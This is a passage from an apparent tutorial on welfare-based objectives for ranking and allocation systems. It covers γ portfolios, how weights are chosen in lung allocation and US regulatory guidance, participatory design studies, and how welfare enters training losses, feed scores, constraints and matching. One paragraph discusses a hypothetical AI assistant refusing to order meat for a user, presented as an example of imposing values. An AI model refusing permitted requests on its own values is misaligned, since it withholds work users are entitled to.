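An operator can often narrow down the policies before deciding who should pick γ, for example by finding the values of γ at which the best policy changes. Policy B is best when γ is between about 0.42 and 2.95, so colleagues who disagree over whether γ should be 1 or 2 can choose B without resolving the disagreement.

One test can rule out some policies whatever γ is. It adds up each policy's values, starting with the worst-off person, and compares the running totals. B's running totals are 3, 10 and 19. A fourth policy, (10, 7, 2), has running totals of 2, 9 and 19, which are never higher than B's. A theorem by the economist Anthony Shorrocks (1983) implies that no isoelastic formula ranks this policy above B, although the first person would prefer it. The test can't decide among A, B and C, because in any pair of them, each policy has a higher running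 total than the other at some point.

Kim and colleagues develop a method for cases with too many possible policies to list. They look for a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every γ from zero upwards. If the required standard is 90%, then for each γ the set must contain a policy that achieves at least 90% of the highest possible p-mean.

In the example, B alone meets a standard of only 75%, because maximin gives it 3 against C's 4. B and C together reach 90%, since the worst case is then γ = 0, where B's average of 6.33 compares with 7 for A. In outline, the algorithm finds such a set as follows:

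1. Start with a γ so high that the best policy there is good enough for every higher value. With three people and a 90% standard, this is about 11.4, where C is best.
2. Lower γ for as long as that policy still meets the standard. C does so until γ is about 2.
3. Find the best policy at that point, which is B, and add it to the portfolio.
4. Repeat until γ reaches zero. B meets the standard all the way down, so the search ends.

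Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies in the portfolio grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where α is the standard and κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. Because this bound depends on the logarithm of κ, a few policies are enough even when the range of rewards is very wide.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three problems and never needed more than ten policies. In a simulation of disaster relief for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, one policy achieved 71% of the optimum at the worst γ, two achieved 90%, and four achieved 99.8%. In a test using data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation whose health workers can phone only some of the mothers in its programme each week, one policy achieved 92%. In a simulated taxi service, three policies achieved 97% but eight achieved only 87%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training.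 In the relief and health problems, the algorithm chose from finite sets of policies trained beforehand, so the percentages compare each portfolio with the best policy in the set, and a better policy may exist outside it.

Kim and colleagues intend the portfolio to show decision-makers how each option would affect different groups, and these effects matter more than the percentages. Policy B achieves over 99% of policy A's score at γ = 0.4, but the third person gets 3 under one policy and 1 under the other.

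## Choosing the formula and its weights deliberately

A portfolio can cut thousands of possible policies down to three or four, but somebody still has to pick one. Hardly anyone has practice deciding whether γ should be 1 or 2, or whether a gain to a poor household should count 2.6 times as much as the same gain to a median-income household.

A weight's effect also depends on how much the quantity it multiplies varies between people. Suppose a clinic rates patients from 0 to 1 on urgency and on expected benefit, and gives each rating a weight of 25. If urgency ratings run from 0.1 to 0.9 and benefit ratings from 0.6 to 0.7, two patients' scores can differ by 20 points because of urgency but by only 2.5 because of benefit, so urgency decides nearly every case despite the equal weights. The clinic would have to score real patients to discover this.

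People who share the same values may still disagree about how much of one to give up for another. Stray and colleagues give the example of free expression and safety on social media, where letting users say anything can make others feel threatened. They list how to resolve such trade-offs as an open problem in their field.

Stating a trade-off openly also invites objections that leaving it unstated would avoid, so officials who expect an outcry have a reason to keep the weights vague. In 2003, the US Environmental Protection Agency analysed an air-pollution plan and, in one of its calculations, valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. Opponents called this a "senior death discount", and the agency dropped it. Counting every life equally also implies a trade-off, though few people notice it. If saving someone with 8 years left counts the same as saving someone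 with 40, each year of the first person's remaining life counts five times as much as each year of the second's.

### Weights that nobody chose

Any system that ranks things has weights, whether or not anyone discussed them. Suppose a feed's operator wants to avoid controversy and so maximises average satisfaction per session. Someone who opens the app 60 times a month then counts 30 times as much as someone who opens it twice. Averaging over people is also a choice of weights, and would count the two equally.

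The same thing happens when an operator adds up different measures. If it adds a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 to the number of minutes watched, one extra minute makes up for the loss of one point of satisfaction. Dividing each measure by its typical spread also sets a rate of exchange, and that rate changes whenever a new group of users makes one of the measures more varied.

A fixed boundary can give one factor extreme weight. From late 2017 until March 2023, hospitals in the United States generally offered a donated lung first to suitable adults within 250 nautical miles of the donor. A dying patient 260 miles away came after a much healthier one 240 miles away. The rule gave those 20 miles more weight than any difference in illness, though nobody had argued that they mattered more.

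### Experts and officials set the weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes the country's transplant rules, replaced that boundary with a composite score. The system rates each candidate from 0 to 1 on nine attributes, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. These were the weights when the score came into use:

| Attribute | Maximum points |
|---|---|
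| Urgency, from expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Blood type that makes a match harder to find | 5 |
| Immune sensitivity that makes a match harder to find | 5 |
| Height that makes a match harder to find | 5 |
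| Cost of transporting the lung | 5 |
| Closeness of the hospital to the donor | 5 |

The network set the weights in four steps:

1. Its lung committee chose the attributes.
2. It invited clinicians, patients and the public to compare the attributes two at a time and say how much more important one was than the other. A standard method, the analytic hierarchy process, turns such answers into weights.
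3. Analysts estimated what different sets of weights would do to deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and travel. Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics-by-Design*, describe a tool that lets people without technical training explore these effects.
4. The committee published a proposal, took comments and sent a final version to the network's board, which approved it in December 2021.

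Anyone can now see that being under 18 earns four-fifths as many points as the maximum for urgency, and can argue that this is too much or too little. The open score also made one mistake easier to correct. Within months, monitoring showed that candidates with blood type O were receiving too few transplants, and in September 2023 the network gave them more points. The earlier modelling had not prevented the error, so even a careful process needs monitoring.

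The US government tried something similar for regulations. Officials compare a rule's benefits with its costs, and traditionally count a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget revised its guidance, known as Circular A-4, to let agencies weight dollars by income:

weight = (median income / the group's income)^1.4

The exponent is an estimate of how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A household on half the median income has a weight of about 2.6, and one on twice the median has 0.38. In the heater case, Ben's €60 would outweigh Ana's €400 if her income were more than about 3.9 times his.

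The economist Arnold Harberger objected in 1978 that weights like these can justify very wasteful projects. If one household has ten times the income of another, the formula counts the poorer household's dollar 25 times as much. A rule that cost the richer household $24 to give the poorer one $1 would pass, although a cash transfer would waste far less. The objection is strongest where such a transfer is available.

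On 31 January 2025, less than fifteen months after the Office introduced the weights, President Trump ordered it to revoke the new guidance and restore the 2003 version, under which analysts add up unweighted dollars and describe the effects on different groups separately. An operator who had copied the official exponent into an objective would then have had to decide whether it was still justified. It would be if the operator had chosen it as a good estimate, but not if the operator had relied on the government's endorsement.

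### The people affected set the weights

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and canteens to places such as food pantries, and volunteers drive it there. Its staff often matched donations to recipients by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas would be fairer but would often mean longer drives. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe how staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations designed a rule for making this trade-off:

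1. The researchers drew up eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate among a recipient's clients and the time since its last donation.
2. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. A model learned weights from the answers.
3. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. They then compared the rule with the learned model and chose the one that better represented their views.
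4. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. With 100 recipients, first place earns 99 points and last place earns none. The system adds the points and shows the top twelve recipients to a member of staff, who decides.

In a test on past donations, the rule distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without reducing efficiency. The points system favours recipients that are broadly acceptable. For example, a recipient that every model ranks tenth gets 90 points per model, while one that half the models rank first and the other half rank fiftieth averages 74.5.

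Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and all but one thought it should depend on the group's role. *WeBuildAI* reports that, on average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the organisation's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Three staff members took part, so each had about 15 votes out of 100. Each recipient representative would have had 3 votes if all eight had models in the final vote. People affected by a rule may therefore choose to leave much of the decision to those who run it.

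The people who would eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that staff at the recipient organisations spoke for these clients because the clients knew little about how the service worked and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Nearly all of the 23 participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700.

How participants were asked also affected their answers. Many found the paired comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations, while one volunteer called writing a scoring rule "robotic". Another participant preferred his written rule, which matched 76% of his later choices, to the learned model, which matched 90%. He believed policy should follow from principles, so he thought it was a mistake to model his case-by-case answers.

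### People choose without knowing their own position

People who expect to gain from a rule have a reason to call it fair. To remove this bias, Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold in society.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Members of a group harvested trees, some in denser fields than others, and participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. The assistant could help where it would raise the group's total harvest most, or it could help the worst-off members. Only some participants knew which field they would have.

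Those behind the veil more often chose to help the worst-off. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this. They also mentioned fairness more often when giving reasons, and were more likely to keep to their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and some stood to gain by switching.

This is good evidence that hiding people's positions changes their choices and makes them more durable. It is less useful for setting the exact formula, because participants had only two principles to choose from. Philosophers also disagree about what someone behind the veil should choose. Harsanyi held that a person with an equal chance of being anyone should want the highest average welfare, which in the earlier example means policy A. Rawls thought people should protect themselves against the worst position, which means policy C. An operator could let participants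 choose among all three policies, but it would still need a way to combine their answers.

### Inferring weights from past decisions

An institution's decisions may reveal weights it has never stated. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents a method for inferring them. This is difficult because a policy can prioritize a group either because the institution values that group more or because the group benefits more.

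Suppose a programme would raise welfare by 10 for each household in one group and by 4 for each household in another. If the programme ranks the first group higher, then 10 times the first group's weight must exceed 4 times the second group's. Any weight above 0.4 times the second group's meets this condition, so a programme can rank a group higher while giving its welfare less weight.

The method assumes that the value of helping a household is

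w · (b₁Δv₁ + b₂Δv₂ + … + a)

where w is the household's welfare weight, each Δv is its gain on one outcome, each b is the value placed on that outcome, and a is the value of helping regardless of the results. Björkegren and colleagues first estimate the gains, then find the values of w, b and a that best explain the order in which the policy ranked households.

They applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor families. Administrators had randomly chosen which of 506 villages would join first, which made estimates of the gains reliable. PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones. But indigenous households also gained much more, and once the method accounted for that, their implied welfare weight was about 16% lower than that of other households (95% confidence interval 4% to 20% lower). The ranking did imply higher weights for poorer, larger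 and less educated households, as did the answers of 429 Mexican residents in a 2023 survey.

The choice of outcome mattered as much as the choice of people. A policymaker who cared only about school attendance should have put richer households first, while one who cared only about consumption should have put indigenous households first.

These weights describe the policy and may not match anyone's intentions. Officials who did not know how much indigenous households would gain may have meant to favour them. To fully separate the two explanations for a high rank, the method also has to assume that some characteristics affect how much a household benefits but not how much the policy values it. The method is therefore better suited to auditing a system than to justifying one. It can show an operator that its past decisions gave some group a low weight, but the operator still has to decide whether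 to keep that weight.

### Whether people's moral preferences are stable

Designers who ask people for their judgements usually ask once, then build the answers into a fixed objective. This works only if people would give much the same answers a week later.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time when one patient had a clear advantage. On three controversial pairs, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Haste did not seem to be the cause, since participants took longer to give the inconsistent answers to controversial pairs. Their answers were least stable when the two patients had nearly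 equal claims by the participants' own apparent priorities.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person on different days agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, not much more than the 73% for models of two different people. Estimation error accounts for part of the disagreement between models of the same person, because even models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%.

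A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar instability among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers to repeated questions about 6% to 20% of the time. Models predicted the least stable people's answers less accurately, and these errors grew over time. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning by considering fewer factors, while others varied at random. More than 1,400 people took part at the start, and those who kept returning may have been more careful than those who left.

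Random variation is the easier problem. If someone favours one patient 85% of the time, asking once gives the other answer 15% of the time. Asking five times and taking the majority reduces this to about 3%, if the answers are independent. Variation on close calls also matters less, because either choice is almost equally good by the person's own priorities.

Lasting changes in people's preferences are harder to handle. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither. The later answer has a better claim if the participant has thought more about the patients and adopted a new principle, but the earlier one does if the participant is tired and has started to look only at years of life gained. An operator can't tell which has happened from the choices alone, and so would have to ask people for their reasons too. If the objective will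 stay in use for years, the operator also needs to set a date for asking people about their preferences again.

### Who has the right to choose

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare the case for letting affected people decide with the case for deferring to experts in ethics. They point out that RLHF does not settle this choice, because the judgements it puts into a system could come from either the public or a panel of experts.

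One argument for democracy is that it produces better results. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and a large group can outperform its individual members. Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to be right and voters judge independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Steingrüber and Baum reply that real voters rarely meet these conditions and that the theorem could also justify relying on a large panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people should vote because nobody can be sure what it is.

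Another argument is that experts who build their values into a system may coerce its users. If an AI assistant refuses to order meat, it imposes somebody's values on a user who does not share them. Whether that is coercion depends on the user's alternatives. A user who can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket. But if everyone had to shop through that assistant, the refusal would be coercive. An operator with many competitors therefore needs a public mandate less than a city that runs the only housing list does.

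Even where coercion is real, a vote may not justify it. As with Democratic AI, the voting rules already contain value judgements, and some of the people affected could reject them. People may also share too few values to guide a system, so that designers have to add their own. Experts might defend their choices by weighting several moral theories in proportion to their plausibility. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone. They favour combining the two in at least some settings, with safeguards against a single system becoming unavoidable.

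People may care about the objective itself as well as what they receive from it. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, a 2024 conference paper by Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, models participants who dislike inequality. Suppose a designer must divide ten hours of tutoring between Ana, who gains 3 points of welfare per hour, and Ben, who gains 2. A designer who maximises the sum gives Ana all ten hours, for a total of 30 points.

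Now suppose Ana loses 0.1 points for every point by which she is ahead of Ben, and Ben loses 0.2 for every point by which he is behind. The adjusted total is

Ana's points + Ben's points − 0.3 × Ana's lead

Giving everything to Ana scores 30 − 9, or 21. Giving her 4 hours and Ben 6 leaves each with 12 points and scores 24, the highest possible. Switching from the first split to the second loses 6 points on the designer's original measure but gains 3 on the measure that includes what Ana and Ben think of the distribution.

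Shirali and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss, as a share of the original total, grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality and does not depend on how many people take part. One person's loss can be much larger, and in the worst case it grows with the size of the group. In the example, Ana's share falls from 30 points to 12. A designer who asks people about the objective should therefore check what happens to each person as well as to the total.

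In *Ethics and Market Design* (2017), the economist Shengwu Li argues that market designers should maintain an "informed neutrality" between reasonable ethical positions. He thinks they should study how each design affects what people with different ethical views care about, and explain this to those who must decide. The lung network's analysts did something like this when they gave the committee estimates of the effects of different weights. Designers who follow this approach don't have to choose the right values, but they still have to judge which positions are reasonable and which consequences are worth measuring. The approach also assumes that somebody else has the authority to decide, which may not be true at a company where the engineers who build the ranking also set its weights.

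### Whether participation only moves the designer's power

A sceptic can say that all these methods leave the designer in charge, because whoever writes the questions largely determines the answers. Much evidence supports this. Lee and colleagues chose the factors for the food-donation rule, partly based on which had reliable data. The veil-of-ignorance studies offered participants two principles, and a committee listed the attributes that the public compared for lung allocation.

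*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers and found that most projects consulted people about particular settings without giving them power over the main design decisions. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) observes that users of recommender systems mostly evaluate designers' ideas. It argues that users, creators and others affected should help set the goals and interpret the tests.

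Consultation can also have no visible effect on the design. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when somebody reports a concern. County documents mention six community meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) found that no official document shows the county considering or rejecting the concerns that researchers recorded among affected families in 2019.

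Some choices are missing from the questions people are asked. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice. For example, a parent can rank five schools but can't use the ranking to ask the district to improve the worst one.

Designers keep a great deal of power, as the sceptic says, but participation sometimes takes some of it away. Participants in Pittsburgh decided how to divide the votes and could replace a model that misrepresented them. A useful test is whether participants could have produced a result that the designer disliked, and whether the designer would then have had to adopt it. The food-donation rule passes the first part but only partly passes the second, because a member of staff still made the final choice for each donation.

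An operator can give up more control by asking open questions before it writes the fixed ones and by including "none of these" among the answers. It can ask about the same issue in two ways and publish any difference in the answers. It can also publish each suggestion with the reason for accepting or rejecting it, which would have revealed the gap in Allegheny's record much sooner. These steps take time, and the Pittsburgh project lasted a year, with 8 of its 23 participants dropping out. A platform with a billion users would have to rely on a sample, and the people left out would need a reason to trust whoever chose it.

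## Building the criterion into a ranking or allocation system

An operator that has chosen a formula and its weights must decide where in the software to put them. Feeds and lending systems both make predictions first and then turn them into a ranking or a decision. The operator can apply the welfare criterion at either stage or use it to correct the final output.

| Place | What the operator needs | How failure shows |
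|---|---|---|
| The training loss, which is the error that training reduces | Welfare values for the training examples, and control over training | Predictions get worse and nobody is better off, or changing the weight has no effect |
| A term in the ranking score | A welfare estimate for every candidate item, and a weight | The order stays the same or suddenly reverses |
| A constraint | A minimum that the system can meet, and a way to check it | No option qualifies, or meeting the minimum costs far more than expected |
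| A correction to the output | Access to the output, and a separate estimate of welfare | The options worth promoting are missing from the output |

### Accuracy as a welfare function

In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that when a system affects people, developers should design it to maximise welfare and treat accuracy as a means to that end. A model trained for accuracy earns one point for each correct prediction, whoever it concerns. This scoring rule is in effect a social welfare function in which everyone gains equally from a correct prediction and has the same weight.

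In one of their examples, a school can give some pupils extra help to pass the exam they need to graduate. The school trains a model to predict which pupils the help will work for. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 1 point to each of 80 pupils and 5 points to each of 20 others, whose graduation depends on it.

| Model | Correct among the 80 | Correct among the 20 | Accuracy | Value to pupils |
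|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76 | 10 | 86% | 126 |
| Second | 66 | 16 | 82% | 146 |

Training for accuracy selects the first model, although the second helps pupils more. Rosenfeld and Xu describe correct predictions as a scarce resource, because a model with limited capacity will always make wrong predictions about some people. Better data and more flexible models reduce this scarcity, but they don't create more places on the school's programme.

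Rosenfeld and Xu also criticise the usual approach for ignoring human agency. People want things, know things that the system doesn't, and act on what they know. A pupil may turn down a place, which then goes unused. When places are limited, pupils compete to look suitable, and the standard they have to reach rises as the others improve. The objective therefore has to include the resource limit:

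maximise the average of u(decision, outcome), using no more places than exist

One objection is that engineers could make predictions as accurate as possible and consider welfare in a later step. Rosenfeld and Xu expect some work to proceed this way but doubt it will be enough. The objection is strong when predictions are good, because the later step can then allocate places well. It is weaker when the errors affect the pupils with the most at stake, because the later step can't detect those errors.

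### Welfare in training or in a later decision

Chen and Hooker set out both methods. In either case, the designer specifies the decision, the people it affects, the goals and the limits on resources, then chooses a measure of individual welfare and a formula for combining everyone's welfare. With a separate decision step, the model is trained to predict as accurately as possible, and an optimisation program finds the allocation with the highest welfare under that formula. Chen and Hooker's bank divided its loan fund this way in the earlier example. The method works with any prediction model, and the operator can change the formula without retraining the model.

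The other method trains the model to minimise

prediction error − λ × W

where W is the social welfare of the model's decisions and λ sets how much it counts. The model's decisions then take welfare into account directly, but the combined training problem can be hard to solve, and every new value of λ means training again.

On the German credit data, a standard model classified 82% of older applicants as good risks and 70% of those under 35. Among applicants who really were good risks, the figures were 91% and 82%. Adding a small welfare term narrowed these gaps when the formula was the product or maximin, but hardly at all when it was the sum. With a larger λ, every formula narrowed them, and accuracy fell slightly. Raising λ from 1 to 100 made little further difference.

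In this test, Chen and Hooker assigned welfare values under which a correct decision adds the same amount whether the applicant would repay or default. Adding up these values amounts to counting correct decisions, so the plain sum measures accuracy. That sum still narrowed the gaps at larger λ, so concern for worse-off applicants can't explain all of the improvement.

### A welfare term in a ranking score

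In a feed, the simplest method is to add welfare to the score. Suppose three posts have the predicted engagement and welfare below, and the system ranks them by

engagement + λ × welfare

| Post | Engagement | Welfare | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

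At λ = 0.4 the order is P, Q, R, the same as without the welfare term. At λ = 0.6 it is R, Q, P. Q overtakes P at 0.43, R overtakes P at 0.44, and R overtakes Q at 0.5. An operator who tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would see no change and might conclude that the welfare term was useless. With thousands of posts, the switches would occur at many different values of λ, so average results would change more smoothly, but one viewer's top few posts could still change abruptly.

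The weight λ sets the exchange rate between predicted engagement and welfare. At 0.5, the system will give up half a point of predicted engagement for one point of welfare. The effect of λ depends on the scale of the welfare score it multiplies.

Comparing pairs of real posts is therefore an easier way to choose λ than debating the number. Reviewers decide which post in each pair should come first, and the operator looks for values of λ that reproduce their answers. If they put Q above both P and R, λ must be between 0.43 and 0.5. If they put R above P and P above Q, no value works, because R ranks above P only when λ is above 0.44, and P ranks above Q only when λ is below 0.43. In that case, the reviewers may care about something that neither the engagement prediction nor the welfare estimate covers.

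### The weight implied by a constraint

An operator can instead require a minimum average welfare and let the system calculate the rate of exchange between engagement and welfare. Suppose posts P, Q and R compete for a single slot, and the system decides what share of viewers will see each one. It maximises average engagement while keeping average welfare at or above the minimum.

| Minimum average welfare | Share of viewers | Average engagement | Implied λ |
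|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | All see P | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0 | 43% see P, 57% see Q | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 50% see Q, 50% see R | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | Impossible | – | – |

The implied λ is the engagement lost for each extra unit of welfare that the operator requires. In the second row, raising the minimum by 0.01 means moving about 1.4% of viewers from P to Q, which lowers average engagement by about 0.0043. Dividing that loss by 0.01 gives a λ of 0.43. At this weight, P and Q have equal scores, so the system can mix them without lowering the overall score. Mathematicians call the implied weight a Lagrange multiplier.

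A constraint therefore sets a weight on welfare even if nobody discusses one. It holds welfare steady while that weight changes with the available posts. With a fixed λ, welfare changes instead. On a day when nearly all the engaging posts are harmful, a constraint may force a large loss of engagement, while a fixed λ may let welfare fall. An operator that uses a constraint can record the implied λ each day and investigate when it jumps.

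The two methods can also choose different posts when everyone has to see the same one. If Q's engagement were 0.55, Q would not come first at any λ, because P or R would always score higher. A minimum welfare of 0.2 would select Q, because it would be the most engaging post that meets the minimum. Constraints can also protect each group separately, as welfare floors do in some language models trained on human feedback.

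### Recommending only when the benefit is likely

A constraint can apply to each recommendation as well as to an average. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies one to a system that suggests outings. The paper defines the value of a trip as the benefit of the activity minus the time and money spent getting there. Popular places can score well on conventional systems even when this value is negative.

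They test two filters:

- The probability filter allows a suggestion only if the chance that the trip's value is zero or more reaches a threshold.
- The regret filter allows a suggestion only if its expected shortfall from the user's best option is below a limit.

The usual ranking then chooses among the suggestions that pass. If none does, the system makes no recommendation and the user decides alone.

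Suppose a restaurant across town has an expected benefit of 10 and a travel cost of 8, while a nearby café has an expected benefit of 6 and a travel cost of 1. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, the chance that the trip is worth making is 69% for the restaurant and 89% for the café. With a threshold of 75%, the system suggests the café, even if the restaurant has the higher engagement score.

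Uğurel and Yabe simulated 250 travellers over 60 days and measured the results on the last day, repeating the simulation five times.

| System | Average trip value | Trips with negative value | Travellers worse off than without a recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Usual recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Probability filter, threshold 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
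| Regret filter | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The usual recommender raised the average slightly but left nearly as many travellers worse off as better off. The filters closed about half the gap between it and a recommender with perfect knowledge of preferences. Uğurel and Yabe put this at roughly two-thirds, but their figures don't support that. Even the recommender with perfect knowledge left some travellers worse off, partly because it didn't account for traffic.

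A strict threshold also has a drawback, since a system that makes no suggestions can't help anyone. Uğurel and Yabe prove that, under certain assumptions, average value rises to a single peak and then falls as the filter becomes stricter. In the simulation, however, average value under the probability filter peaked twice, at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, and at 0.9 the filter blocked every suggestion.

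The simulation calculated travellers' gains from trips with the same kind of formula that the recommender was designed to estimate, so real gains would probably be smaller. Operators of commercial platforms may also dislike a system that withholds about half of its suggestions. Withholding suggestions makes most sense when users can choose well on their own and a bad suggestion makes them lose something they can't recover.

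### Re-ranking by values

People outside a platform can sometimes reorder its output, even though they can't change its training loss. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* reorders posts from X's For You feed by its weighted sum of Schwartz's values. The language model GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the weights run from −1 to 1. The score excludes predicted engagement, but tied posts stay in X's order.

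The researchers checked the ratings against 4,562 posts that people had labelled. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual annotators differed from the average of the others by 1.07. One weakness of the scale is that a rating of 0 covers both posts that don't express a value and posts that contradict it, so a post attacking tolerance gets the same tolerance rating as a post unrelated to it.

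In the first experiment, 141 participants compared posts from their own feeds in X's order and in an order based on one of the values they rated most highly. They identified the value-based feed 76% of the time, versus 50% by chance. The rate was 90% for preserving nature but only 47% for avoiding upsetting others.

In the second experiment, 250 participants set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one. Adjusting more sliders therefore gave people finer control but made it harder to tell whether the system had followed their instructions.

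These results show that a language model can turn stated values into a visibly different feed. Testing whether people are better off with that feed requires field experiments on attitudes and well-being. The system also chose its top 20 posts from up to about 270 that had already passed through X's engagement ranking, so it could promote a thoughtful post only if X had selected it.

### Nash welfare on a matching platform

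On a dating or recruitment site, a ranking affects the welfare of the people being ranked as well as the people viewing it. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) measures each user's welfare by their expected number of matches, where a match requires two people to see and like each other. It compares a method that maximises total matches with one that maximises the Nash product of users' expected matches on each side.

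A small example based on one of theirs shows the difference. Ben and Dan would both certainly like Carla. Carla would certainly like Ben and would like Dan with probability 0.8. She always looks at the first profile on her list but looks at the second only half the time.

| Carla's list | Ben's expected matches | Dan's expected matches | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben always first | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
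| Ben and Dan take turns | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.35 | 0.45 |

Maximising the total always puts Ben first, because Carla likes him slightly more. Dan would then have twice as many expected matches in Ben's place on the list, so economists say that he envies Ben's allocation. Maximising the Nash product makes them take turns in first place, which removes the envy and lowers the total by 3.6%.

On a full platform, the calculation is harder because each match depends on two lists. Tomita and Yokoyama's method improves the lists on one side while holding the other side's fixed, then switches sides and repeats. In each round, a user's weight is 1 divided by that user's current expected number of matches, so an extra match counts four times as much for someone expecting 0.5 as for someone expecting 2. The method may end with a good arrangement that isn't the best possible one.

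The experiments tested the methods on simulated users, 75 on one side and 50 on the other. In one setting, no user was more popular overall than any other.

| Method | Expected matches | Envious pairs among the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Each list sorted by its viewer's own preferences | 78.9 | 892.9 |
| Total matches | 136.4 | 20.5 |
| Nash product | 136.0 | 0.1 |

Most of the gain in matches came from considering both people's interest, and switching from there to the Nash product reduced matches very little. Envy increased under most methods when some users were far more popular than others, but the Nash method averaged only 2.5 envious pairs on the larger side even at the most extreme setting. Platforms that want a compromise can set the inequality aversion γ between 0 and 1.

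Expected matches are still only a proxy. They depend on predictions of who will like whom, and they don't measure whether the people who match are glad they met.

### Non-linear welfare over many decisions

Systems often make many decisions over time about the same people, and luck affects the results. A designer using a non-linear formula has to choose between scoring each possible outcome and scoring each person's expected welfare, as with the coin toss for the heater. Suppose two districts share a repair crew for a year. A risky plan gives them welfare of (10, 2) or (2, 10) with equal probability, and a steady plan always gives them (5, 5). The table scores both plans by maximin.

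| Plan | Expected returns | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | (6, 6) | 6 | 2 |
| Steady | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |

The welfare of expected returns averages each district's results across the possible years, then takes the lower average, which favours the risky plan. Expected welfare takes the lower result in each possible year, then averages those, which favours the steady plan. With the plain sum, both calculations give 12 for the risky plan and 10 for the steady one.

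A non-linear formula also causes problems in training. Reinforcement learning normally gives the system a reward after each step and trains it to maximise the total. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why a formula that depends on people's ranking generally can't be split into such rewards. Suppose the score counts the lower of two people's totals twice and the higher total once. Giving one more point to a person who is at least a point behind raises the score by two, while giving it to the person ahead raises the score by one, so the right reward for a step depends on what each person has already received.

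- If the totals are 10 and 2, giving the point to the first person yields a score of 15, and giving it to the second yields 16.
- If the totals are 2 and 10, the first person's point yields 16 and the second person's yields 15.

The better choice depends on what each person has already received, so no fixed reward for helping the first person can be right in both cases. The designer can solve this by giving the system the running totals and rewarding each step with the resulting change in the welfare score. At totals of 10 and 2, the score is 14. Helping the first person raises it to 15, for a reward of 1, and helping the second raises it to 16, for a reward of 2. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score.

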